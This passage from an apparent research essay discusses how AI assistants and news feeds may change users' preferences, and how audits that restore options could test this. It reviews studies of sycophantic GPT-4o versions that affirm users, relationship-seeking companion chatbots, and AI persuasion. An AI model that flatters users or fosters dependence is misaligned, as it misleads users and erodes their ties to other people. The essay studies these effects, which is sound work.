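The trial ended on day 28 without a restoration phase, so nobody knows whether the personal group went back to preferring humans a month later, or would have with some encouragement. To find out, the researchers could have added a second month in which they asked a random half of the personal group to take their daily problem to a friend, while the other half carried on with ChatGPT. The trial would have needed more people. Even with about 330 in each of three groups, and a shift of the size the researchers found, a reversion ratio of 0.5 would have an interval from roughly 0 to 1.

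Several of the same researchers think that going back would be hard. An essay by Shi, Fang and colleagues, *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026), argues that people usually come across emotional support from an AI by accident, while drafting an email or preparing for a doctor's appointment, and that the experience redirects their later choices. The essay calls this path dependence. It argues that because an AI is always available and never distracted, returning to friends who are sometimes busy or tired comes to seem harder.

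That may be true, but the trial doesn't test it, since it only followed people in one direction. The five-minute experiments give some reason for doubt. Experience shaped the next choice there too, and a single chat with a human moved people back towards humans. If preferences depend that much on the last conversation, they might be easy to reverse. A month of practice could make them harder to reverse, but the trial would have needed a second phase to test that.

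### Three weeks with a sycophantic assistant

The way an assistant talks may also make friends less appealing by comparison. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, studied sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to affirm whatever the user thinks. They randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to no AI or to one of three versions of GPT-4o: one that agreed with users, one that stayed neutral and one that challenged them. Those given an AI had 12 conversations with it over three weeks about dilemmas such as whether to end a friendship.

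People generally prefer to take personal problems to friends and family. The sycophantic group's preference for friends and family over their assigned AI was 0.37 points weaker, on a seven-point scale, than the neutral group's. The difference appeared early and lasted for the three weeks. The sycophantic group was also slightly less satisfied with its real-world social life (an average of 5.51, against 5.70 in the neutral group), though it spent no less time with other people.

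The study includes people without an AI, which is useful for an audit. But they filled in only the first and last surveys, whereas the researchers measured the advice preference every week and asked about each person's own assigned chatbot. So the group without an AI can't show what the preference would have been without any assistant. The comparison with the neutral group isolates the effect of agreement but provides little evidence about the effect of having an assistant at all. The researchers also picked dilemmas in which the user was considering something unwise, which made an effect easier to find. Nobody followed up with participants after the three weeks.

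Another of their experiments suggests how an assistant can displace a friend who is still available. After one conversation with the sycophantic version, people expected to need more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand the same problem, and felt more strongly that they had already talked it through enough. Both effects were small. Because the friends were available all along, an auditor trying to restore the option would probably have to withhold the assistant for certain problems, or prompt people to raise those problems with a friend first.

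Offering alternatives side by side may not be enough either. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try all three versions, unlabelled and in random order, and pick one to continue with. A majority (54.6%) picked the sycophantic one. Those who did were more likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say its advice was the most useful. A lack of alternatives can't explain their choice, because they had just tried the others. If an audit gave people back a more candid assistant and they still wanted the flattering one, the reason might be an ordinary liking for flattery. However, the trials were only three turns long, so people had little time to discover what the candid version was good for.

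### Wanting a companion more and enjoying it less

Of these experiments, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) came closest to measuring reversion after long exposure, but it did so for the wrong group. The researchers varied how strongly an AI behaved like a friend by using a steering vector, a set of numbers added to the model's internal activity to make it warmer and more personal, or subtracted to make it colder and more formal. They recruited 2,028 British adults to talk to one of five versions every weekday for four weeks.

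At first, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones, but by the twentieth session the gap had fallen to 4 points. Yet people who had talked to the relationship-seeking versions felt sadder each week when their conversations ended, and at the end of the month they rated their chance of seeking AI companionship in future about 6 points higher. Kirk and colleagues describe this as wanting separating from liking, a pattern known from research on addiction. They estimate that for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one more person came to want the AI more while liking it less.

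This makes it harder to choose a measure. An auditor who asked people how much they enjoyed the AI would find that its appeal faded on its own, and might conclude that no restoration was needed. People's answers about what they intended to do next would suggest the opposite.

Losing access also seems to have affected the answers. Most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the AI, and 44% of them spent extra time saying goodbye to it when the study ended. If removing something makes people want it more for a while, an audit that starts measuring on the day of removal will count that temporary reaction as a lasting preference.

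Kirk and colleagues ran a parallel study with 1,506 other people, who had one session with the AI and answered a survey a month later, with no sessions in between. By then, interest in AI companionship did not detectably differ between people who had used a warm version and those who had used a cold one. The researchers had not asked the question straight after the session, so they can't tell whether this was full reversion. The single conversation may have changed people's intentions for a week or two, or it may never have changed them.

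The people who talked to the AI for four weeks did shift their intentions, but their final measurement came on the last day of use. Sending them the same one-month survey would have produced the first estimate of how far a preference induced by weeks of AI companionship fades once people stop using the companion. It still wouldn't have been a restoration in the full sense, because nobody would have offered participants an alternative.

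The study also tested a possibility raised by the feed experiments, that the system's stored data sustains a preference. Half of the participants used a version that remembered earlier conversations. They noticed the memory, but it hardly affected how appealing or engaging they found the AI. In Ibrahim and colleagues' study, people felt increasingly understood even though the researchers wiped the chat history every time. In these experiments, at least, much of the change seems to have been in the users.

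### Taking AI help away

Another line of research does remove the assistant and test people afterwards, though it measures skill and effort rather than preferences. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave some people an AI helper for a series of problems, took it away without warning, and set everyone three more problems to do alone. Participants could skip any problem, and they lost no money for skipping or answering wrongly.

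| Problems done alone | Solved, after AI help | Solved, never had AI help | Skipped, after AI help | Skipped, never had AI help |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues dropped people who solved too few of the early problems, but weak participants with an AI could meet that cutoff by copying its answers. They fixed this in the second experiment by testing everyone beforehand. The gap in solved problems shrank, and the difference in skipping was no longer significant. Both effects appeared again in the reading experiment.

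Skipping is a choice, but it doesn't by itself show that a person's preferences changed and stayed changed after the AI was withdrawn. A person may skip a fraction problem because she can't do it, or because it now feels slow, and still care as much as before about being able to do it. Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers shift people's sense of how long a task should take.

The results do suggest that an audit of preferences could mistake lack of practice for loss of interest. Suppose the news reader has spent a year reading an assistant's two-paragraph summaries in place of long reports. If she gives up on page two when the auditor withholds the summaries, she may have lost interest in investigations, or she may be out of practice at reading them. A short comprehension test beside the menu of articles and a few weeks to get used to long reports again would both help distinguish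 the two. It isn't clear how long she would need, since Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after removing the AI and don't know whether the effect lasts hours or months.

### How quickly AI persuasion fades

Follow-up studies of AI persuasion give a better idea of timing. They measured opinions rather than preferences, but they are the only experiments here that contacted participants again several months after a conversation with an AI.

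*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) has the longest follow-up. British adults rated their agreement with a policy before and after a text conversation with an AI or a human who tried to persuade them. A control group chatted with an AI about something neutral. In September 2026, the researchers asked 2,782 of the participants for their ratings again, typically ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9, about 14% of its original size. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. In a separate experiment, an AI got people to donate much more to a charity than professional fundraisers did. Four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

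More of the effect remains after shorter intervals. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's persuasive effect remained after one month. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), Democrats spent five minutes discussing with a chatbot how Republicans think about environmental policy. A week later, they felt only about 0.15 standard deviations warmer towards Republicans than a control group that had chatted about cats and dogs.

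Together, the one-month and ten-month results suggest that the fading slows over time. If an effect lost the same proportion every month and had 40% left after the first, about 0.01% would remain after ten months, but the measured figure was 14%. The two experiments used different models and issues, so the comparison is rough, but the results fit a pattern in which most of a shift disappears and a small part stays.

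These experiments did not restore any options. Participants went back to their ordinary lives, forgot some of the arguments and heard others. A shift that an assistant caused may therefore fade just because the assistant has stopped. If an audit removes the assistant and offers an alternative at the same time, its results can't show which change caused the reversion. The audit would need another group that loses the assistant and gets no alternative.

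Preferences formed through daily use may well last longer than opinions formed in fifteen minutes, just as household energy savings lasted longer after two years of letters than after the first few. Nobody has made the same comparison for assistants. Persuasion also works largely through information. Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversations with more checkable claims tended to be more persuasive, and this kind of change is more like learning something, whether true or false, than growing attached to a companion.

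### The withdrawal and return of GPT-4o

In August 2025, OpenAI unintentionally carried out something like a restoration on a very large scale. When it launched GPT-5, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT and moved users to the new model immediately. According to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* (2026), it changed course within 24 hours after overwhelming requests from paying customers. GPT-4o then returned for paying subscribers. When it announced the model's retirement in January 2026, OpenAI (2026) said that some subscribers had preferred GPT-4o and had wanted more time to move important uses, such as generating creative ideas. The company retired it from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, but kept it available to developers.

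By then, only 0.1% of users picked GPT-4o on any given day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). This is not necessarily the result of an audit, even though the company gave the option back and hardly anyone chose it.

The figure can't support that reading. It is a percentage of all users, but only subscribers had regained the option. If one user in twenty had a subscription, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of the people who could choose. The figure also leaves out anyone who used GPT-4o once a week. The alternatives had changed too, because OpenAI had released GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which it considered good enough to make the switch viable. Some people may have moved because the new models were better, and others because they stopped bothering to change the setting. Without a control group, there is no way to tell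 how many moved for each reason.

The quick reversal also limits what the episode can show. A day is too short for people to lose their taste for GPT-4o, so those who went straight back to it had no change in preference to reverse. Their return shows that a preference survived a brief interruption. A better test would have let people use only GPT-5 for several months and then offered them the old model again.

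Researchers have studied the protest mostly through online posts. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) examines the first reactions and treats the sudden removal as a rupture in a relationship for people who saw the model as a partner. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), about 27% of the 1,482 posts analyzed expressed this kind of attachment. Others described work routines built around the model's quirks. Many objected to losing the model without notice or choice, and one user wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), a much larger analysis, likewise found that users' experiences with the model and their trust in OpenAI together made up only about 30% of the discussion. Collective action made up another 11%, and user rights and AI governance 10%. Part of the demand for GPT-4o may therefore have been a demand to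 have a say, which could be strong even among people who would seldom have used the model.

Posts also come from the people who mind losing GPT-4o most. Someone who switched to GPT-5 and didn't miss it had no reason to post, but an audit would need to count these people and find out whether they would have gone back.

It is also unclear which system the episode tests. If the system under audit is GPT-5, GPT-4o is the foreclosed option and its return is the restoration. But GPT-4o may also have shaped what its users wanted. The Decoder describes its style as complacent and people-pleasing, and it was the model in the 28-day trial, where personal conversations moved people towards confiding in an AI. If the system under audit is GPT-4o, bringing it back resumed the exposure, and restoration would mean bringing back whatever it had displaced, such as conversations with friends. The period to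 study would then begin in February 2026, when OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT for good. Posts about the model can't show whether its former users turned to people, to another chatbot or to nobody.

Some users still wanted GPT-4o back in the autumn, eight months after OpenAI retired it. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, describes supporters campaigning as OpenAI was about to withdraw the oldest of the versions it had kept for developers. One proposed that OpenAI publish the trained model under a suitable licence so that the company would no longer have to run it. The share of GPT-4o's users these supporters represent is unknown. OpenAI could have found out by retiring the model for a random half of its subscribers a few months before the rest and asking both halves whom they now talked to.

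## What reversion and its absence can and cannot prove

Whether a preference reverts is evidence of how it formed, but not proof. If the news reader goes back to long reports once they return to her feed, that suggests she had adapted to doing without them, whereas continuing to scroll past them suggests she has learned that she prefers short items. This reasoning comes from Elster's *Sour grapes*, but Elster allows exceptions. He mentions lasting preferences that come from addiction and learned preferences that reverse without any further learning, which could happen through forgetting.

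### When the preference stays

If the reader ignores the restored reports for two months, she may just be following a routine of opening the app on the train, tapping the first short item and carrying on until her stop. Her surroundings may also have changed. Over the year, her colleagues may have started talking about short items at lunch, or alerts she signed up for may keep drawing her back to them, as the accounts people followed may have done on X.

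Another possibility is that she never gave the reports a proper second try. An experiment in *Preference Discovery* (Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig, 2019) shows how easily this can happen. In it, 646 people in the United States played an online shopping game. In each round, players had a small budget to spend on bread, which was always available, and on whichever of ten invented fruits were on sale. A unit of bread earned 65 points. Each fruit had a fixed value for each player, between 50 and 80 points, but players saw only a rough estimate of it until they bought a unit. Points converted into money, so finding the best fruits raised a player's earnings, but trying a bad one reduced them.

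Players tried many fruits early on and fewer new ones later. Among those who had 20 rounds, three-quarters bought nothing new in the last five. They behaved as if they knew what they liked, although many of them did not know.

| By the end of the game | Players with 10 rounds | Players with 20 rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Had tried every fruit | 16% | 50% |
| Had tried every fruit that was worth more than bread | 26% | 58% |
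| Had tried every fruit that looked better than bread | 59% | 89% |
| Had tried every fruit that looked better than bread, but missed one that was better | 36% | 33% |

The players in the last row had no obvious reason to keep exploring, and doubling the number of rounds hardly changed their share. A stricter count that excludes anyone who might still have gained from experimenting comes to about one player in eight.

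The players' guesses were right on average at the start. When they overestimated a fruit, they bought it and found out, but they stayed away from fruits they underestimated, so they kept those mistaken beliefs. After 20 rounds, the fruits they still hadn't tried were worth about 15 points more than they believed.

Players were less likely to have tried a fruit if it was seldom on sale, if their first guess about it was low, or if the other goods on offer looked attractive. Long reports in the narrow feed have all three disadvantages, since they are rare, the reader has a low opinion of them, and they appear next to short items she likes. Restoring the reports makes them common, but it doesn't raise her opinion of them or make the short items less tempting, so she could scroll past them for years without finding out whether she would enjoy one.

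In their game, Delaney and colleagues assigned players their tastes, so the results show how people explore, not whether they have to discover their real tastes this way. Players learned everything about a fruit from one purchase, whereas a reader who finds one report dull learns little about the next. Stopping early also reduced earnings only modestly, since players with 20 rounds still earned about 90% of the maximum.

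Even a preference the reader has learned may rest on poor evidence, for example if the last three long reports she read were all about planning disputes. Elster would give more weight to the preferences of someone who has experienced both alternatives. He also says that a learned preference should not reverse merely because its object becomes unavailable. An auditor could apply this criterion by hiding short items from some of these readers for a few weeks. If their liking for short items then faded, it had depended on the feed and was not simply learned.

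### When the preference returns

If the reader starts opening long reports again, she may be responding to the change itself. Elster gives an extreme example, from the economist von Weizsäcker, of a person so keen on novelty that she always wants more of whatever she has least of. Applied to a feed, with Elster's figures multiplied by eight, the example starts with 4 long reports and 12 short items a day. The app then offers her 6 and 4, then 2 and 6, then 3 and 2. She welcomes every change because it gives her more of what was scarcer, but she ends up with less of both. So if the reader welcomes the restored reports, that is poor evidence that she had wanted them all along.

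### The pull of the forbidden

People sometimes want something because they can't have it. Elster calls this counteradaptive preference formation, and his example is someone who prefers London while living in Paris and Paris while living in London.

Boissonnet and Ghersengorin (2025), in *Grabbing The Forbidden Fruit*, discuss a 1972 ban on phosphate detergents in Miami-Dade County, Florida, introduced for environmental reasons. Some consumers who had not previously preferred phosphate detergent began buying it in neighbouring counties and smuggling it home, at extra cost. People in Miami were also more likely than people in Tampa to praise how well phosphate detergent worked. The comparison was not randomised, so other differences between the two places could have contributed.

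Psychologists have two main explanations for such reactions. According to reactance theory, people respond to a restriction because they value their freedom to choose. According to commodity theory, things become more attractive when they seem scarce or take effort to get.

Boissonnet and Ghersengorin built a model of choice that is compatible with both. It sorts options into types, such as detergents with and without phosphate, and gives the person two rankings. The welfare ranking orders options by how much satisfaction they provide. The reaction ranking also captures her urge to push back against a restriction. She chooses in two steps:

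1. Within each type, keep the best available option by the welfare ranking.
2. Among the options that remain, pick the best by the reaction ranking.

In a version for the news app, the reader can choose a short item, a long report in her feed, or a long report on the publisher's website, which requires a separate login. The welfare ranking places the feed report above the website report because it takes less effort to reach. The reaction ranking places the website report first, the short item second and the feed report last.

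When all three are available, she rules out the website report in step 1 because the feed report is better. In step 2, she picks the short item over the feed report. If the app removes long reports from the feed, the website report becomes the best report left. She prefers it to the short item, so she logs in to read something she used to ignore. If the app brings the reports back, she returns to short items.

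On the standard view of rational choice, removing an option a person wasn't going to pick should not change what she picks, but here it does. Boissonnet and Ghersengorin acknowledge that effects unrelated to restriction, such as the tendency to favour a compromise between extremes, can produce the same pattern.

An audit therefore needs to report the direction of the change along with the reversion ratio. On the earlier 100-point measure of interest in long reporting, suppose the never-exposed and restored groups both average 40, while the still-exposed group averages 52 because its members are annoyed at losing the reports. Then R = (52 − 40)/(52 − 40) = 1. R is also 1 if the narrow feed lowers interest to 28 and restoration brings it back to 40. Interest depended on the available options in both cases, but the feed raised it in the first and lowered it in the second. Reporting the three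 averages next to the ratio makes this difference visible.

A reader who never noticed the loss cannot react against it until she learns of it from the auditor. In the model, the urge to react disappears once a person has the option back, so an interest that lasts for many months probably has another cause. The auditor should avoid a label such as "for two months only", which would keep the reports scarce and remind the reader that she will soon lose them again.

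### New information and changed choices

The reader also learns things from the restored reports. If she learns from one that her local hospital is under investigation, she may start reading long reports because she now knows why they matter to her, not because she has been released from an adapted preference. People who had asked for an AI listener and got a human may also have changed their minds because of what they learned, since many found the human less judgmental than they had expected.

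Strack and Taubinsky (2026), in *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency*, show that a changed choice reveals little when the person may have learned something in between. They examine experiments in which people choose once in advance and again later. Researchers have often treated a systematic shift in one direction between the two choices as a sign of time inconsistency, meaning that people's preferences about the same outcome change just because it is closer.

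One well-known example is an experiment by Read and van Leeuwen. About half of the participants chose a healthy snack a week in advance, but only about 20% did so when they got a surprise chance to choose again on the day. It looks as if temptation overcame their better intentions. Strack and Taubinsky reproduce the figures with people whose preferences never become inconsistent:

- On the day, people have a 20% chance of feeling gorged, in which case the healthy snack is worth 5 units more to them than the unhealthy one. Otherwise the unhealthy snack is worth 1 unit more.
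- People who don't know in advance how they will feel choose the healthy snack, because the expected advantage of the unhealthy one is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2.
- If 38% of people are in this position and the other 62% already know how they will feel, the share choosing the healthy snack in advance is 0.38 + 0.62 × 0.2, or about 50%.
- On the day, everyone knows how they feel, and 20% choose the healthy snack.

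About 30% of people switch to the unhealthy snack, and nobody switches the other way. Even a shift this large and one-sided can occur without weakness of will.

Their general result covers choices between two options, and choices from longer lists with a natural order in which people like an option less the further it is from their favourite. In these cases, the choices rule out consistent preferences only if everyone who ranked one option above another in advance later reverses that ranking. In the snack example, everyone who had planned to eat the healthy snack would have to switch. Strack and Taubinsky know of no experiment of this type that has found this pattern.

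Estimates of how inconsistent people are can also depend heavily on what they learned and when. In another example, a person plans to split a task equally between two periods, but when the time comes she does an average of only 45% of it in the first. Strack and Taubinsky estimate her focus on the present under 14 sets of assumptions, all of which fit the data exactly. On their scale, 1 means no bias and lower numbers mean more focus on the present. The estimates run from 0.15 to 8.17, so the same behaviour could come from extreme impatience or extreme concern for the future.

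An audit addresses a different question but has a similar problem. Random assignment controls for outside events, but not for what people learn from the restored reports, because only the restored group receives them. Any difference between the restored and still-exposed groups could therefore reflect release from adaptation, learning, or both.

Strack and Taubinsky find that time inconsistency can be measured when people can price the options in something whose value to them stays the same between the two choices, such as money in the distant future. An auditor could similarly ask how much money, payable in a year, the reader would want to give up long reports for a month. Asking before and after the restoration would show how far her valuation had moved, but not why. In their setting, adding data on whether people would commit to one option in advance doesn't help.

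Some changes are also noise. In 21% of choices in Delaney and colleagues' game, players bought a good they knew was worth less than another on offer. Strack and Taubinsky likewise find that stable differences between people explain only a small part of how they revise their choices. Averaging across hundreds of readers can remove much of this noise, but auditors should not label a particular reader as adapted just because she came back.

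### Tests that separate the explanations

An audit result can be evidence without being proof. Suppose an auditor initially thinks adaptation is as likely as all the other explanations combined. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that 70% of readers who had adapted come back within two months, and that 30% of other readers do too, because of novelty or something they read. A return then raises the probability of adaptation from 50% to 70%, and a failure to return lowers it to 30%. If a follow-up after a year screens out most temporary returns, cutting the 30% to 10% while the 70% stays the same, a return raises the probability to about 88%.

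Different explanations call for different tests.

| Result | Rival explanation | Extra test | What would support the rival |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The preference returns | Novelty | Follow readers for a year. | Interest fades after a few weeks. |
| The preference returns | Pull of the forbidden | Give a random half a notice that doesn't mention any earlier restriction. | Mostly the readers who learn of the restriction come back. |
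| The preference returns | New information | Ask the never-exposed group to read the same reports. | Their interest rises by as much. |
| The preference returns | Readaptation to the new feed | Change the feed again, for example to mid-length explainers. | Interest follows the feed once more. |
| The preference stays | Options never retried | Have readers sample both long reports and short items. | Interest in long reports recovers after the sampling. |
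| The preference stays | Habit | Deliver the news by evening email for a few weeks. | Readers choose long reports once they are outside their routine. |
| The preference stays | Changed surroundings | Switch off the alerts and follows that a random half acquired. | Mostly that half comes back. |
| The preference stays | Influence that readers don't know about | Tell a random half what the feed did, then ask everyone whether they endorse the change. | Informed readers reject it more often. |

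People who never lost the reports also need to sample them, because reading six investigations could make anyone like them more. In the invented audit from earlier, the never-exposed group, who had never used the app, averaged 40, and the restored group, who had lost the reports, averaged 34. Suppose the auditor pays a random half of each group to read six long reports and six short items. The average then rises 4 points to 44 among the never-exposed readers and 9 points to 43 among the restored readers, so the gap shrinks from 6 points to 1. Most of the apparent lasting change in taste would then have been a low opinion of the reports that the readers had not tested.

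People may resent having to read what they don't want, which could reintroduce reactance. Paying them and letting them pick from a range of subjects should reduce that risk.

A longer follow-up can account for the effect of novelty, but only if researchers follow the comparison groups for as long as the group whose option was restored. It is little help with people who never try the option, like the stuck players in the shopping game.

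Telling readers about the system's influence can bias their answers. The message could state the facts, for example that the app cut the long reports in a reader's feed from three a week to none after she skipped a few. She may then say she wants them back, but only to please the researcher or to show that no app controls her. Her choices some weeks later are better evidence than her first answer. It would also help to tell some readers who are still exposed to the system, without restoring anything. If they start looking for long reports elsewhere, knowing about the loss was enough to revive their interest.

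Asking whether people endorse the change has a weakness. Someone who has resigned herself to a loss, like Elster's fox, may endorse her resignation too. Elster thinks that adaptation usually lowers a person's opinion of what she can't get, while deliberate character planning aims to raise her opinion of what she can get. An auditor with ratings from before the shift could check which of these happened. Suppose the reader once rated long reports 7 out of 10 and short items 6. If she now gives them 3 and 6, that looks like sour grapes. If she gives them 7 and 8, she may have made an effort to enjoy what the app offers.

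Elster also treats wanting things one can't have as a sign that one's wants are not generally adaptive. A reader who complains that the app has no crossword and too little local sport is evidently not adjusting all her wants to what the app offers, which makes it somewhat more likely that her indifference to long reports is her own. Elster considers this weaker evidence than the freedom to choose otherwise, and people can adapt in one area but not in another.

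### Whether adaptation is a moral problem

Suppose the audit produces an unusually clear result. With the narrow feed, the reader is content and rates the app 8 out of 10. After the long reports return, she reads two a week, the same as comparable people who never used the app, and she still does a year later. The extra tests find no sign that novelty, reactance or new information explains the change. However, she now rates the app 7, because she never has time to finish everything she wants to read. Philosophers disagree about whether the narrow feed wronged her, and about what the audit adds to the question.

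Elster's main argument, set in the Industrial Revolution, imagines people who are content with village life. Industry makes them richer but raises their wants faster than it can satisfy them, so they become less content, although they would be miserable if they had to go back. They preferred village life before the change and prefer industrial life after it, so a utilitarian who knows only how people rank the options has no grounds for recommending either. A utilitarian who can add up satisfaction has to recommend the village, because people were more content there.

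The same calculation favours the narrow feed, by 8 to 7. Elster finds such a conclusion unacceptable. He argues that if any loss of satisfaction, however small, outweighed any gain in autonomy, it would be right to solve social problems by handing out tranquillisers. He holds that in some cases "the autonomy of wants overrides the satisfaction of wants." On this view, the reader's return to long reports counts in favour of the restored feed. Even her complaint does, because it shows that she now wants more than she can get. But Elster also says that beyond some point the pursuit of more goods becomes a kind of addiction, so he doesn't think more wanting is always better.

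But if the reader had tried both kinds of article and still preferred the short ones, he would treat her new preference as the one that should count.

*Autonomy, Adaptation, and Rationality* (1999) rejects this argument's starting point. It argues that adjusting one's desires to what is possible is compatible with being autonomous and rational, and that Elster's conclusion comes from a defective idea of human experience and rationality, also present in rational choice theory more generally. If that is right, the audit has shown that the reader's preference depended on her feed, but not that anything was wrong with the preference.

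Elster also admits that he can list ways people acquire wants that are not autonomous, but can't say what makes a want autonomous. The philosopher Ben Colburn tries to fill this gap with the idea of covert influence. He argues that a person is necessarily unaware of what explains her adaptive preference, and that this undermines her autonomy because she has decided on the preference less for herself. This also explains why character planning, which a person does knowingly, can be compatible with autonomy.

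The word "necessarily" matters for the news reader. The fox can hardly think "I call these grapes sour only because I can't reach them" and still sincerely believe that they are sour, so his preference depends on his not seeing where it came from. The reader didn't know that her feed had dropped long reports, but she might have lost interest even if she had known, in which case her ignorance was incidental. So on Colburn's view, her return to long reports isn't conclusive, especially since the restoration came with a notice. The most useful evidence would come from readers who learned what the feed had done but did not get the reports back. If their indifference disappeared as soon as they knew, it had probably depended on their not knowing.

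Donald Bruckner defends many adaptive preferences as fully rational. On his view, a preference normally gives a person some reason to act on it, though other reasons can outweigh it. Preferences are generally sensitive to people's past choices, and he thinks this supports a presumption that adaptive ones are rational too. He relies on the person's own appraisal of her preference to identify the bad ones.

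By this standard, reversion is no evidence of an earlier mistake. A reader can sensibly care less about long reports while the app has none and care about them again when it does. The auditor would have to ask her what she thinks, on reflection, of the preference she had with the narrow feed. It passes Bruckner's test if she says it suited a busy year, and fails if she says she had let her standards slip. He admits that reflective endorsement needs more work as a standard. People can endorse irrational preferences after thinking about them, but requiring full information about every alternative would be too demanding. An audit with sampling falls between reflection alone and full information, since the reader judges her preference after reading at least a few of the reports she had gone without.

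Dale Dorsey thinks the focus on adaptation is a mistake. He takes no position on whether the standard examples of adaptive preferences are a problem, but he claims that if they are, it can't be because they are adaptive.

Suppose the reader's neighbour has never liked long reports, and no feed influenced that preference. Both of them miss an investigation into the local hospital, and both go there for an operation that the investigation would have warned them about. If missing the report is bad for the reader, it is just as bad for her neighbour. And if reading short items instead does the neighbour no harm, it is hard to see why it should harm the reader just because of how she came to like them. On this view, the auditor should have measured what people lose by not seeing the reports, which the reversion ratio does not show, whether it is 0 or 1.

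The reader might have a complaint against a company that changed what she wanted, even if she is no worse off than her neighbour. But that complaint rests on what the company did to her, and it would be just as strong if the change had been permanent.

*The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* answers Dorsey more directly. It agrees that only some adaptive preferences are problematic, but attributes the problem to a specific error of reasoning in which people change the meaning of the reasons behind their preference. The reader might once have followed the news to be well informed, by which she meant understanding how a hospital could fail its patients. A year later she still says she wants to be well informed, but now she means having seen the day's headlines. Her neighbour, who never had the older standard, has not made this switch.

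An auditor could look for this error by using the baseline survey to ask people why they read the news and what they mean by their answer. The survey would have to take place before the feed has had time to change their reasons or what they mean by them. A menu of articles or a count of clicks would not reveal this error.

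## Using audit results to penalise induced preference change

An audit shows what a feed has already done to its readers. A company could also try to prevent unwanted shifts while it trains the feed, by lowering the training score whenever readers' preferences move too far. Carroll and colleagues made an early proposal for such a penalty in 2022. The penalty relies on predictions of how preferences move, and restoring options could help to check those predictions, though the proposal doesn't include this step.

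### Predicting a shift before launch

The method starts from logs of what earlier feeds showed people and what they picked.

1. Train a neural network to estimate each user's preferences at each moment. Nobody can observe preferences directly, so an assumed rule about how people choose turns each estimate into a predicted pick. Training adjusts the network until its predictions fit the picks in the logs.
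2. Simulate the new recommender. The network predicts what a user would pick from the first slate, adds that pick to her history, updates its estimate of her preferences and goes on to the next slate. The average of many runs gives the expected course of her preferences.
3. Simulate a feed that the designers trust, for the same user. Earlier feeds may already have changed her, so another network works back from her later picks to her likely preferences at the start, and the simulation runs forward from there.
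4. Measure the distance between the two courses.
5. Train the new recommender on simulated users, and subtract a penalty that grows with the distance.

### Safe shifts and the distance from them

Carroll and colleagues name a few preference changes that they trust, which they call safe shifts, and treat any large departure from these as a warning, rather than trying to define a bad change. This is deliberately cautious, because the method also penalises the recommender for harmless changes that aren't on the list.

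They use two baselines. The cruder one is the user's initial preferences, so any change looks suspicious. The other is her "natural" shifts, ideally the changes she would go through if she knew about all the available content and had full control over how her tastes developed. Nobody has data on such a person, so they use the random recommender instead, which at least has no strategy for steering her.

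The distance compares two valuations of the same items. For each item the user picks from the new feed, take its value to her given the preferences she has developed with that feed, and subtract the value it would have had under the safe preferences. Then add up the differences:

D = Σₜ E[ xₜ · uₜ − xₜ · vₜ ]

Here xₜ describes the item she picks at time t, uₜ is her preferences with the new feed, and vₜ is her safe preferences. The dot multiplies matching features and adds up the products, and E is the average over possible courses of events. The recommender then maximises

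Σₜ E[ xₜ · uₜ ] − ν₁ D(initial) − ν₂ D(natural)

where ν₁ and ν₂ set the size of the penalties. Rearranging this gives a weighted sum of three valuations of the same picks: by the user's current preferences, by her initial ones and by her natural ones. The experiments weighted all three equally, which corresponds to setting ν₁ and ν₂ to one third.

### The penalty in the news app

Suppose the company is choosing between a narrow feed, from which the reader would pick 12 short items a week, and a mixed one, from which she would pick six short items and six long reports. The invented figures below show how much she would value one item of each kind.

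| Her preferences | Short item | Long report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At the start | 4 | 7 |
| After a random feed | 5 | 6 |
| After the narrow feed | 7 | 2 |
| After the mixed feed | 5 | 7 |

The scores for one week are then as follows.

| | Narrow feed | Mixed feed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Value by the preferences the feed produces | 12 × 7 = 84 | 6 × 5 + 6 × 7 = 72 |
| Value by her initial preferences | 12 × 4 = 48 | 6 × 4 + 6 × 7 = 66 |
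| Value by her natural preferences | 12 × 5 = 60 | 6 × 5 + 6 × 6 = 66 |
| Distance from initial preferences | 36 | 6 |
| Distance from natural preferences | 24 | 6 |
| Score with a penalty of one third of each distance | 84 − 12 − 8 = 64 | 72 − 2 − 2 = 68 |

Without the penalty the narrow feed wins by 84 to 72, and with it the mixed feed wins by 68 to 64.

The example also shows that the formula ignores her interest in items she no longer reads. In the first table, her remaining interest in long reports after the narrow feed is 2, but the narrow feed would score the same if it were 0 or 7. If her liking for short items had stayed at 5, her distance from natural preferences would be zero even though her interest in long reports had collapsed, which is the kind of change an option-restoration audit is meant to detect. This omission matters less in Carroll and colleagues' own simulation, which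 places preferences on a circle, so that moving away from one kind of content means moving towards another. They say other distances could replace theirs. A better one for this purpose would compare how she values everything on a fixed menu, including the items her feed leaves out.

### Results with simulated users

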